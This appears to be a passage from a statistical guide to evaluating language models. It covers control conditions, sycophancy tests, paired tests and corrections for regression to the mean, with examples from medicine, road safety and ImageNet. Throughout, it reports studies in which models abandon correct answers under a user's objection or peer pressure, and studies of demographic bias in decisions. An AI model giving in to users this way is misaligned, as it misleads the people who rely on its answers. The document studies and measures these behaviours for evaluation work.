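Repeating the same prompt measures only random variation. At temperature 0 the answers may not vary, even if changing one word would flip many of them. A paraphrase also measures the model's sensitivity to wording, so it is a suitable control for edits that replace words. For edits that add words, a suitable control is to add an irrelevant sentence. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* to study how instructions about reply format affect sycophancy. Their filler sentence was as long as the instruction it replaced but contained no instruction.

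Training can include a similar control. Schröder retrained models on the same data with a different seed, which shows how many results change without any change in the data. A team that suspects that certain training examples damage safety could also train a second model on harmless examples and compare the two.

The control should use the same items as the test. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models invented cases, such as loan applications, and changed details that shouldn't affect the decision. For comparison, they made 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. About 5 percent of those decisions flipped, at temperatures close to 0, while changing names and other demographic details flipped only 2.2 percent on average. This is probably because the control cases were more borderline than the others, so 5 percent is only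 a rough guide. Even against that rough guide, changing the credentials of a source in finance cases had a large effect, flipping 22.6 percent of decisions.

Basu and Chakraborty also describe a better-matched control, in which they replace random words in each case 20 times, but their rule for using it is flawed. They count a case as a win if the tested edit flips the decision more often than the random edits do, and require wins in over 55 percent of cases. A case whose decision didn't flip can't be a win, so the share of wins can't exceed the flip rate, and even the finance result would fail.

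### Matching the size of the edit

Paraphrases that change more text flip more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their problems at home. About 6 percent of its answers flipped when the paraphrase changed 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent flipped when the paraphrase changed 60 percent. A control that changes more text than the tested edit could therefore hide a real effect, while one that changes less could make the edit appear to have an effect when it has none.

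The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times to reword each case so that the share of changed tokens came within half a percentage point of the target. If every attempt missed, they used the closest one that didn't exceed the target. The paraphrases matched almost all the gender edits but usually fell short of edits that rewrote much of the text. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase also changed just one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

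They used this control to re-examine MedPerturb, which had found that models' medical decisions depend on a patient's gender and writing style. MedPerturb has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about the care each patient needs. Its four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add hesitant phrases, or add colourful language. Testing each edit on each question, with two Llama models and five measures of change, gave 120 tests. Only 5 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model. A set of 100 descriptions is too small to rule out a modest gender effect, but the original evidence for one looks weak.

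The conclusion would have been different if the control had been a repeat of the unchanged prompt instead of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed more answers than expected by chance. Of those 14, 12 were indistinguishable from a paraphrase. The choice of control probably explains much of the difference between these results, but not necessarily all of it, because the two tests used different measures and the paraphrase test was more demanding.

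### Paired tests and output probabilities

Some cases are so borderline that almost any edit changes the answer. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues compare the two edits within each case, subtracting how far the output moved after the paraphrase from how far it moved after the gender swap. If gender matters no more than wording, these differences should average zero or less. A paired t-test then checks whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain.

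A flip rate is a single figure for the whole set, so it needs a different test, the paired bootstrap. The software randomly draws as many cases as the set contains, with replacement, keeping each case's two results together, and recalculates the difference between the flip rates. It repeats the draw and the calculation 1,000 times. The spread of the differences shows how much the result depends on which cases happened to be in the set.

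Flip counts miss any change that doesn't alter the final answer. Suppose the probability of a refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The most likely reply is still a refusal, so comparing the most likely replies shows no flip, even though failures have become three times as common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the whole set of output probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In this example it is only about 0.02, but the tester can calculate it from the model's probabilities without waiting for a rare failure, so a consistent shift becomes visible across many items.

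In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the divergence detected moderate effects reliably, while flip counts detected them hardly more often than they raised false alarms. The φ coefficient failed completely when 99 of 100 answers were the same, and a model that refuses nearly every harmful request gives similarly uniform answers. But the divergence requires token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal, and it works for one-word answers but not for long replies. Without those probabilities, the tester can estimate each item's p from repeated runs.

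Some effects remain under the stricter control. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the probabilities shifted consistently in one direction, and changing a biography's gender to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40 percent.

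The divergence has no direction, so it counts more refusals and fewer refusals alike. This matters for another of the paper's results, on DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions about people. Changing a person's described race from white to Black multiplied the odds that Llama 3.1 70B answered "yes" by about 2.7 on average. Yet neither this nor any of the 13 other demographic changes passed the paraphrase test, which compared only the amount of movement. Paraphrases could match that amount by raising some odds and lowering others, so the result doesn't rule out discrimination. A safety tester should compare both the net loss of refusals and the total number of changes with the control.

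### Asking again without the objection

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond to a user's disagreement. Their method, SycoLens, replays short conversations, about 760,000 in all. Each contains a question, the model's earlier answer copied exactly, one line from the user, and a request for a final answer. The line is one of nine, such as "Are you sure?" or "I'm certain this was wrong". A matching control deletes that line and leaves everything else identical. The effect of an objection is then

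effect = average over items of (flip rate with the objection − flip rate without it)

Running the control is more reliable than calculating it with the formula (1 − μ)(1 − ρ), which assumes independent runs. A model that can read its first answer tends to repeat it. On the hardest arithmetic problems in the study, second answers from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash would have differed from the first 27 to 41 percent of the time if they had been independent. In the control, they differed at most 1.1 percent of the time.

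The formula can therefore greatly overstate the false decline in a conversation. If a model flipped 25 percent of its answers under objection and the tester subtracted 30 percent for luck, the results would hide a serious weakness. Assuming no false decline would also be a mistake, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26 percent of its answers on hard problems without any objection. The tester has to run the control on each model.

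Models seem to keep an answer mainly when they identify it as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment in which the earlier answer was presented as another model's. The model being tested switched away from that answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2 percent) or hidden (31.3 percent).

The text of the earlier answer also affects the result. Huang and Zhang also had the model judge whether someone acted wrongly in 240 short stories, and looked at cases where it had given its less frequent verdict. An independent second answer would have returned to the usual verdict 79 percent of the time. The model returned to it only about 33 percent of the time with its own answer in context, and about 42 percent with just a bare verdict in context. A control that shortens the first answer to "B"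 would therefore give a different result from one that keeps the full reply.

Some recent models almost never change their verdicts. In 24,000 replays of its first answers to the stories, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict twice, neither time in the control.

Deleting the objection shows its total effect, but not which part of it is responsible. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a benchmark on which models had given in more often when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. In its milder versions, the early objection named a specific answer and the late one didn't. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 points. Once both objections named one, models gave in less to the early objection in three of five comparisons. Moving the instruction about reply format from the objection to the question raised the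 rate of giving in by 19.0 points for one model and lowered it by 7.8 points for another, on the same 36 questions. The control should therefore keep that instruction in the same place.

### When an objection undoes a lucky answer

Huang and Zhang also replayed minority verdicts, which a model gives in fewer than half of its runs on a story. The user then claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict, the model's usual one. Nine of the ten models in the main analysis returned to their usual verdict at rates 32.5 to 76.8 points higher than in the control. What the user said made little difference, although most models were less likely to drop the minority verdict when the user agreed with it. Huang and Zhang conclude that models mostly drop minority verdicts because they are returning to their usual answers, not because they are deferring to the user.

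When a test keeps only correct first answers, the flips beyond those in the control may not all be sycophancy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in only 20 percent of runs and happens to get it right the first time. If the user simply asks again, the model may repeat its lucky answer, so the control shows few flips. An objection may prompt it to reconsider and give its usual wrong answer. The objection caused that flip, so it belongs in the excess over the control, but calling it sycophancy would be misleading. To estimate how much of the excess comes from such flips, the tester can ask each question several times in separate conversations and report the excess separately for questions the model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.

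Luck explains only part of the changes in verdict. Even on stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict in all 21 earlier runs, the fairly confident opinion changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than the control did. Such stories accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models this opinion affected most.

### Counting corrections as well as losses

Huang and Zhang compared their method with 14 earlier sycophancy tests. Seven had a partial version of the control, and the others had none. Many tests also track only the answers that were correct at first.

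In *Who Flips?*, for example, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions at temperature 0, kept the correct answers, and showed each model an argument for a wrong option. Between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of the answers flipped, depending on the model. They say that high rates are "not a selection artifact", since even the answers that a weak model first got right were easy to flip. That is convincing at 97.3 percent, because hardly any model would change so many answers just because it was asked again. At 17.5 percent, a control that repeats the question without the argument would be useful, because some of those answers might have changed anyway.

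They also found that telling the models an argument was the models' own earlier reasoning raised flips by 7.1 points on average. This finding doesn't need that control, because both conditions used the same questions and arguments and luck in the first answers affected both.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tracked questions that the models first got wrong as well as those they first got right. They tested models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways, such as claiming to be an expert. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 43.1 and 41.8 percent of cases, but from a wrong answer to a correct one in only 14.0 and 12.5 percent.

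These percentages have different denominators, so they need converting to shares of all questions. Using each model's accuracy on the original pool of 300, about 24 and 20 percent of all questions would go from right to wrong, and 6 and 7 percent from wrong to right. If a challenge only made the models answer afresh, the two shares would be about equal, as they are when nothing changes between two runs. The imbalance shows that the challenges lowered accuracy, even though the study has no control without them. It doesn't show that the models believed the user, because changing a correct answer always produces an error, while changing a wrong answer may just produce another wrong one.

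*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) measures both harmful and helpful changes against a control. It shows a model the opinions of several simulated peers and uses a group with mixed opinions as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, peers who were all wrong increased harmful changes much more than peers who were all right increased helpful ones.

Without the corrections, a tester can also misjudge how a model responds to pressure. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, objections made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers far more often than correct ones, apparently because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5, when faced with a fairly confident opinion, abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, and it usually showed no working when it changed an answer.

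### Calculating the excess over the control

Suppose a model first answers 200 questions correctly. The tester replays each conversation ten times with an objection and ten times without it, and gets these invented results:

| Questions | Flips in 10 replays with the objection | Flips in 10 replays without it | Difference in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | +60 points |
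| 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | −10 points |

The model flips in 20 percent of replays with the objection (400 of 2,000) and 12 percent without it (240 of 2,000), an excess of 8 points. If independent runs of these questions failed 18 percent of the time, a tester who subtracted that figure instead would find an excess of only 2 points.

To calculate the uncertainty, the tester should treat the 200 questions, not the 4,000 replays, as the independent units. Ten replays of one question tell us little about other questions. The standard deviation of the 200 differences is 22.1 points, so

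standard error = 22.1 / √200 = 1.56 points

The 95 percent interval, clustered by item, is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.56, or 4.9 to 11.1 points. Treating all the replays as independent would give 5.7 to 10.3 points, which is too narrow. Clustering by item but ignoring that both conditions used the same items would give 2.9 to 13.1 points, which is wider than necessary. A paired bootstrap over items would give nearly the same interval as the clustered calculation.

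The 8 points are a net effect. Some answers that flip in the control might have held under the objection, as with the 20 questions in the last row. The tester therefore can't conclude that the objection caused exactly 8 of every 20 flips.

### Fragility that the control removes

A control based on paraphrases may seem to excuse a model for being unreliable. If a diagnosis changes 14.9 percent of the time when the patient's gender changes, a patient won't be reassured that rewording a sentence changes it almost as often. Users phrase requests in many ways, so a refusal that disappears after a harmless rewording is a safety problem whether or not the tested factor contributed to it.

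The control is still needed, even though the objection is right about the harm. The total flip rate shows how often the answer changes in the tested condition, and the excess over the control shows how much the tested factor adds. Reducing the total may also take a different fix from reducing the excess. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to ignore gender could remove at most about 0.8 of its 14.9 points, while making it less sensitive to wording might remove most of them. So the tester should report the total, the control rate and the excess, with an interval for the excess.

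A factor may have a real effect even when the excess is near zero, because a supposedly harmless paraphrase can change the meaning. Yang and colleagues note that even small changes of wording in a medical case can alter its emphasis or suggest a different diagnosis. Some flips in the control would then be reasonable responses to new information, which would make the control rate too high. Before concluding that a factor has no effect, the tester should have people check a sample of the paraphrases for changed meaning.

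## Correcting a result that has already been collected

A team that has already run its tests can often still correct the result, but how much it can recover depends on which data it kept. Take these invented results for 1,000 items, each run once before an update and once after it:

| | Passed after | Failed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Failed before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
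| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The pass rate fell by 10 points on the 900 items that first passed, but by only 4 points, from 90 to 86 percent, on all 1,000 items. With ρ = 0.6, the decomposition derived earlier splits the 10 points into 4 points of noise, 2 of uneven change across items and 4 of change in the average. The true pass rate on the selected items therefore fell by 6 points rather than 10, from 96 to 90 percent.

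### Testing losses against gains

Selection doesn't inflate the 4-point fall, because it includes every item, but the fall could still be chance. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks this using only the items whose results changed. If the average pass rate had stayed the same, a flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the 140 flips would behave like tosses of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the test calculates

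(b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 50)² / 140 = 11.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and one as high as 11.4 less than once in 1,000 tests. The team can also calculate the probability exactly. A fair coin lands heads at least 90 times in 140 tosses with a probability of about 0.0005. The standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(140 − 1.6) / 1,000 = 1.18 points

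so the 95 percent interval for the fall is 1.7 to 6.3 points. Treating the two pass rates as if they came from different items would give a standard error of 1.45 points, which is too large.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the exact version to check whether changes that make a model cheaper to run reduce its accuracy. They gave Llama 3.1 8B about 25,000 questions under various conditions. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what a tester would have reported after keeping only the questions that the original model got right.

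| Change to the model | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy | Decline on initially correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command run again) | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 1.5% |
| Different chips | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 3.1% |
| Compressed to 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 10.2% |
| 8-bit attention and stored context (KV-FP8) | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 11.6% |

Only the KV-FP8 version was significantly worse than the original (p ≈ 0.00002). The filtered test would have shown a decline of 10 percent or more for both 8-bit versions, even though FP8 was as accurate as the original. Rerunning the unchanged model gave a decline of only 1.5 percent, so most of the 10.2 percent decline for FP8 probably comes from it failing some items the original passed while passing others the original failed.

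McNemar's test doesn't work on the filtered items, because they can't show any gains. If nothing had changed, the 900 items would still have produced about 36 losses and no gains. The test assumes that losses and gains are equally likely when nothing has changed, which gives that result a probability of about 1 in 69 billion, so it would almost certainly flag an unchanged model as worse. Even on the full set, the test shows only that the average fell between the two measurements. It can't separate the update's effect from that of a new judge or a change at the provider, and identifying which of the 90 items really got worse requires more runs of each.

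Kübler and colleagues point out that items on which both models agree add cost but don't help to detect a decline. They ran the original model ten times on each MMLU-Pro question and found 5,604 questions, nearly half, on which the result never changed. Leaving those out kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips in the KV-FP8 comparison. This filter doesn't favour losses over gains, because it removes steady failures as well as steady passes and uses separate runs. However, the pass rate on the remaining questions no longer describes the whole benchmark.

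The test needs the result of each item, which teams don't always keep. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, compared ordinary and compressed versions of four models on four benchmarks, with 500 questions per comparison. The largest change was a fall of 3.2 points, but they couldn't run McNemar's test on it because they had saved no results for individual questions. They could only calculate how large a fall such a test would be likely to catch. For an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level, this is approximately

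smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of items)

With 500 questions, the smallest detectable change is 4.0 points if 10 percent of answers flip and 2.8 points if 5 percent do. The 3.2-point fall lies between the two, so it is unclear whether it was real. For the 1,000 items in the example, with a flip rate of 14 percent, the smallest detectable change is 3.3 points. Zhuang and colleagues recommend publishing the numbers of losses and gains, which would let any reader run the test.

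### When the failed items are gone

Suppose the team threw away the 100 failed items and knows only how many there were. If the old model is still available, the team should run it again on the 900 selected items and use those runs as the baseline. If the provider has retired the old model, the team can subtract the expected noise, (1 − μ)(1 − ρ), using an estimate of ρ from elsewhere, such as an earlier test–retest study of the same model on similar items.

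Medical researchers use the same idea. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists remedies for regression to the mean in pain trials, including correction formulas based on test–retest correlations.

The table shows how the answer depends on ρ. The team can calculate the second and third columns from the selected items, but needs the discarded items as well for the last two.

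| ρ | Noise | Real fall on selected items | Part from uneven change | Part from change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 points | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| 0.6 | 4 points | 6 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0.7 | 3 points | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 8 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 1 point | 9 points | 5 points | 4 points |

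An error of 0.1 in ρ changes the estimate of the real fall by only one point here, because the old model passed 90 percent of items. If it had passed 50 percent, the same error would change the estimate by five points. The number of failures also varies by chance, so even if ρ is exactly 0.6, the 95 percent interval for the real fall is about 4 to 8 points.

No estimate of ρ can recover the change in the average. The new model could pass none or all of the 100 missing items, so its overall pass rate could be anywhere from 81 to 91 percent, which means anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1 point. The team could assume that every item got worse by the same amount, which would give an average fall of 6 points, or that every pass probability shrank by the same proportion, which would give 5.6. Both figures are too high in this example because the new model did much better than the old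 one on the items that first failed. If the team still has the text of those 100 requests, it would do better to send them to the new model, which would take 100 runs and recover the 4-point fall without any estimate of ρ.

A tester who estimates ρ from the correlation between the results before and after the update will subtract too much, because both noise and real changes caused by the update lower that correlation. In the table of 1,000 items, the correlation is 0.35. Using it as ρ would put the noise at 6.5 points and the real fall on the selected items at 3.5, instead of 6. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) describes the same problem in a model of repeated biological measurements, where the correlation between measurements depends on real change as well as measurement error.

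If the judge gives a score, such as a harmfulness rating, instead of a pass or fail, the formula has to change. *Regression to the mean* (Khan and Olivier, 2023) derives a similar split for measurements that follow the bell curve. Older formulas assumed that the two measurements had the same distribution, while this one allows the average and spread to change and the correlation to be negative.

### Adjusting the baseline of each item

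Subtraction corrects only the total. Shrinkage adjusts the baseline of every item by moving its observed pass rate toward the average for the whole set. With one run per item, the adjusted baseline is

ρ × (the item's own result) + (1 − ρ) × μ

With ρ = 0.6 and μ = 0.90, an item that first passed gets a baseline of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.90, or 96 percent, and an item that first failed gets 0.4 × 0.90, or 36 percent. The new model passed 90 percent of the items that first passed and 50 percent of those that first failed, so the changes from baseline are −6 and +14 points. Weighting these changes by the number of items in each group, 900 and 100, gives −4 points, which matches the change over the whole set.

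For one run per item, this gives the same answer as subtraction. Shrinkage becomes more useful when items have several runs, or different numbers of runs. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, an item that passed x of K runs gets

adjusted baseline = (x + a) / (K + a + b)

In the example, a is 0.6 and b is 0.067. An item that passed all five runs gets an adjusted baseline of 98.8 percent, and one that passed three of five gets 63.5 percent. The adjustment is smaller for items with more runs. When the team averages over the selected items, the new model's results don't need this adjustment because they weren't used in the selection.

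The amount of shrinkage depends on a + b, which acts like that many extra runs at the average pass rate. It equals 1/ρ − 1, or 0.67 in this example, so a single real run counts for more than the average pass rate. *DIAG* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how often questions on different mathematical topics yield useful training examples, but it sets a + b to a small constant instead of estimating it from the data. That may work well for choosing topics, where the aim is to avoid overreacting to a few lucky questions, but it can badly distort a safety comparison. If the team used 10 extra runs in the example, an item that passed once would get a baseline of 91 percent, and nearly all of the 10-point decline would be attributed to noise.

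The method can also fail if the items' pass rates don't follow a beta distribution. In the earlier example where 6 percent of items never pass and the rest pass 96 percent of the time, μ and ρ are again about 0.90 and 0.6. An item that passed five times should have a baseline of 96 percent, but the formula gives 98.8. The team would then attribute a drop of nearly 3 points to the update even if the update had changed nothing.

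Repeated labels cause a subtler problem. If the judge labels one output ten times, the team still has only one run, and entering ten passes into the formula would give a baseline of 99.4 percent instead of 96 percent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated ratings of an item by the same model tend to share their errors. On a version of its test with balanced labels, ten ratings carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. The paper adds a parameter for this correlation and recommends at least five ratings per item to estimate it.

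Teams whose judges use more than two labels, such as refusal, partial answer and full answer, can use the method in *Don't Pass@k* (2025). It replaces the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, its counterpart for several categories, and gives an interval as well as an estimate. The paper recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. This rule guards against false alarms, but it is stricter than testing the difference directly and would miss some real declines.

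### Regression with a control group

If the team has a second run of the old model on some of the items, it can use analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. This method compares a treated group with a control group while allowing for their first measurements. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the standard equation:

later result = a + b × (first result) + c × (group)

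Here the group is 1 for items sent to the new model and 0 for items sent to the old model again. The coefficient b measures how strongly the first result predicts the later one, and c is the effect of the update.

Comparing the changes in the two groups can show an effect where there is none. Suppose that the update has no effect, and that by chance 92 percent of the items for the new model passed the first run, against 88 percent of those for the old model. With ρ = 0.6, we'd expect later pass rates of 91.2 and 88.8 percent. The new model's group would fall by 0.8 points and the other would rise by 0.8, so the update would appear to lower the pass rate by 1.6 points. Comparing only the later results would make the new model look 2.4 points better. ANCOVA subtracts b times the 4-point difference in first results, or 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, from that later difference, which gives the correct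 estimate of zero.

In the example with 1,000 items, suppose the team had randomly sent half of the items to each model for the second run. These are the expected pass rates:

| | Items that first passed | Items that first failed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model again | 96% | 36% |
| New model | 90% | 50% |

ANCOVA would estimate c as −4 points. But the equation assumes that the update has the same effect whatever the first result was, and here the effect is −6 points for items that first passed and +14 for items that first failed. To show this difference, the team has to add a term that multiplies the first result by the group, and its coefficient would be −20 points.

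If the team kept only items that first passed, every item has the same first result, so b has no effect. ANCOVA then compares 96 percent with 90 percent, which is the same comparison a fresh baseline gives.

Clifton and Clifton warn that their methods are for continuous measurements, not binary ones. Comparing the four percentages above is still sound, but a straight line fitted to pass rates from several runs can predict values above 100 percent. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the odds of a pass. Dividing the items at random also matters because, if the control items are easier than the others, the noise in a single first run makes b too small, and the adjustment removes only part of the difference between the groups.

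### Mee and Chua's test

Without a control group, researchers sometimes use a test that Mee and Chua published in 1991. Regression to the mean has no effect, on average, on people whose first score was exactly at the mean. The researcher therefore fits a line that predicts the second score from the first, and uses it to predict the second score of someone who started at the mean. If this prediction differs from the mean by more than chance would explain, something other than regression to the mean must have changed the scores.

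*Regression toward the mean* (Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke, 2008) illustrates the correction with eight students who failed a language test, took a refresher course and sat an equivalent test. Their average score rose from 57.4 to 60.4, and an ordinary paired test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.043, which would usually count as evidence that the course worked. Mee and Chua assumed the average for all students was 75. The fitted line then predicts that an average student would score about 80 on the second test, but with so few students the p-value is 0.16.

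The test requires the average for the whole population, which researchers often don't know. Ostermann and colleagues therefore repeat it for a range of possible averages and see whether the conclusion changes. For the eight students, the lowest p-value at any average was 0.0504, so the effect was never significant. For 214 migraine patients treated with homeopathy, the improvement in quality of life was significant for any average below 55 points. The German population averages about 50, so Ostermann and colleagues conclude that regression to the mean can't explain all of the improvement. The study had no control group, so the test can't show whether the rest came from the remedies, a placebo effect or other treatment.

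On the full set of 1,000 items, the test gives the right change. The new model passed 90 percent of the items that first passed and 50 percent of those that first failed, so the line predicts a pass rate of 86 percent at the average first result of 0.90, the same 4-point drop as before. But the test treats that average as exactly known. If the team estimated it from the same 1,000 items, the result will look more certain than it is, and McNemar's test is a better choice.

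The test doesn't work on the 900 selected items because every first result is a pass, and a line can't be estimated without variation in the first results. Selecting items on several runs, such as at least four passes in five, would leave a little variation, but Ostermann and colleagues note that the test has low power when all first scores lie at one extreme.

They also warn against filling in a missing correlation with a plausible guess. In one trial of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, they judged that the drug "probably" had a real benefit if the correlation was 0.2 or 0.5, and "most likely" had one if it was 0.8. The method also assumes that a treatment adds the same amount to every score. Some treatments supposedly lower high values and raise low ones, which looks like regression to the mean. In simulations with selected patients and a correlation of 0.7, the chance of wrongly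 finding such an effect rose from over 10 percent with 20 patients to 55 percent with 100. An uneven change in a model can produce the same pattern, with losses on reliable items and gains on unreliable ones.

### A model for yes-or-no answers

Wilson's method, which produced the estimates for women at risk of HIV, handles binary data directly. Wilson distinguishes four levels of information that a study may have kept: data on the selected subjects only, also the number of subjects rejected, also the rejected subjects' first measurements, or also their later measurements. If each item was run once and scored pass or fail, the number of rejected items also tells the team their first results, because they all failed. Without this number, the team doesn't know μ and can't calculate the expected noise.

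The model predicts each answer from the same person's previous answer and from whether the study was under way, using logistic regression. It assumes that answers had settled into a steady pattern before the study, so the overall rate in the unselected population helps to determine the coefficients. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the observed answers most likely. From these, Wilson calculates the long-run rates with and without the study, and the share of the observed change that the study caused:

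share due to the study = (rate without it − rate with it) / (first rate − rate with it)

Wilson's data included two follow-up visits. A safety tester with only one later run couldn't estimate the model's three coefficients, because the tester would have only two percentages, the 90 percent of items that first passed and the 90 percent of those that passed again.

The bigger problem is that Wilson's model includes no lasting differences between people beyond their most recent answer, so it predicts that a selected group will drift back to the average of the whole population. Selected test items don't drift all the way back, because some items are reliably easier than others. Suppose the new model passes 90 percent of the selected items and would have passed 96 percent without the update. The update then caused (96 − 90)/(100 − 90), or 60 percent, of the decline. Replacing the 96 percent with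 the whole set's average of 90 percent gives (90 − 90)/(100 − 90), so the update would seem to have caused none of the decline. Wilson acknowledges that lasting differences would make the estimated effect too small.

The method is more distinctive when a study selects people on one question and reports results on another. Wilson models the two answers together, using the odds ratio to describe how closely they are related, and assumes that the study doesn't change that relationship. A tester could use this approach after selecting items by refusal and measuring something else, such as whether the reply offers safer alternatives. But the result can depend heavily on the statistical model. For whether women's most recent sex had been unprotected, Wilson attributed 69 percent of the decline to the study under one version of the model and 46 percent under another.

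### Dangerous roads and mixed test sets

Road engineers have a similar selection problem, because cities put safety measures where people have died. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (Auerbach, Eshleman and Trangucci, 2018) studies New York's Vision Zero programme. The city prioritised about a third of its road segments, where about 70 percent of pedestrian deaths had occurred between 2009 and 2013. Deaths there fell 27 percent, from an average of 99 a year to 72 in 2016. On the other roads, deaths rose 20 percent.

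Auerbach and colleagues treat this "mirror image" as a sign of selection, because it is implausible that the programme made the other roads so much more dangerous. A safety tester can make the same check if the failed items are available. But a mirror image shows only that regression to the mean is present, not how large it is. In the example with 1,000 items, 50 of the 100 failed items later passed, but 36 would have passed without any change.

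They first tried Robbins' formula, which estimates the expected number of deaths on a road that had x deaths:

expected deaths = (x + 1) × (roads with x + 1 deaths) / (roads with x deaths)

New York had 632 segments with one death and 40 with two, so the expected number of deaths on a segment with one death is 2 × 40/632, or 0.13, over the next five years. The formula requires no assumption about how risk varies between roads. Applied to all the priority roads, it predicted only 52 deaths a year, so the 72 actual deaths would mean the programme had increased deaths by 38 percent.

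That is hard to believe. The likely explanation is that the city chose roads by their dangerous features as well as by deaths, so a priority road with no deaths was probably more dangerous than an ordinary road with none. The formula treated them alike and corrected too much.

A hierarchical Bayes model instead moves each estimate toward the average for similar cases. Auerbach and colleagues described roads by features such as layout, speed limit and lighting, and used 2,404 deaths in 12 cities to estimate how much each feature matters. Estimates for features with little data stay close to the average for their group. Using this model, they estimated the reduction due to the programme at about 18 percent, two-thirds of the original figure. The 90 percent interval ran from 1 to 40 percent, so the programme may have done very little. Even this interval may be too narrow, because they treated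 the road features and sampling weights as exact.

The same approach helps when a test set mixes subjects. Suppose the 1,000 items consist of 200 requests about copyrighted material, which the old model refuses 62 percent of the time, and 800 other requests, which it refuses 97 percent of the time. The overall average is still 90 percent. If the correlation between runs is 0.49 within each group, it is 0.6 over the whole set, because part of the difference between items is the difference between the groups. The false decline is then:

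| Requests | Passed first run | False decline | Expected false failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 124 | 19.4% | 24 |
| Other | 776 | 1.5% | 12 |
| All | 900 | 4.0% | 36 |

Subtracting 4 points is correct for the 900 items together. But a team that reports the copyright requests separately and subtracts the same 4 points would attribute about 15 points of noise to the update. The team should instead estimate μ and ρ for each subject, using a hierarchical model to stabilize the estimates for subjects with few items. The results can still be misleading if the model leaves out a feature that influenced the selection, as Robbins' formula did with the roads.

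### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Machine-learning researchers met this problem well before they tested language models for safety. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, ImageNet-v2. This suggested that the models generalized poorly to even slightly different photographs.

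Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new photographs as easy as the old ones. They showed each photograph to about ten paid annotators and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that the label was correct. They chose new photographs from Flickr so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, recognized that noise in the annotators' scores would make the match inaccurate. Most of the Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their labels than the ImageNet photographs, which had already been filtered. A Flickr photograph approved by seven or eight annotators out of ten was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score. In a simplified version of their model, using 10 annotators per photograph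 produces a new set in which 71 percent of photographs are as good as the originals and 29 percent are no better than the unfiltered candidates. With 40 annotators, the share that are no better than the candidates falls to 9 percent.

To check this, they showed photographs from both sets to 40 new annotators each. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original set and 80.7 percent for the new one, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71 and 73 percent. Both figures are probably higher because the requirements for annotators were stricter, but the same requirements applied to both sets and wouldn't explain why the order reversed. Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in the original data. When they matched photographs using five annotators and checked the result with the others, the first five had overestimated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 percentage points.

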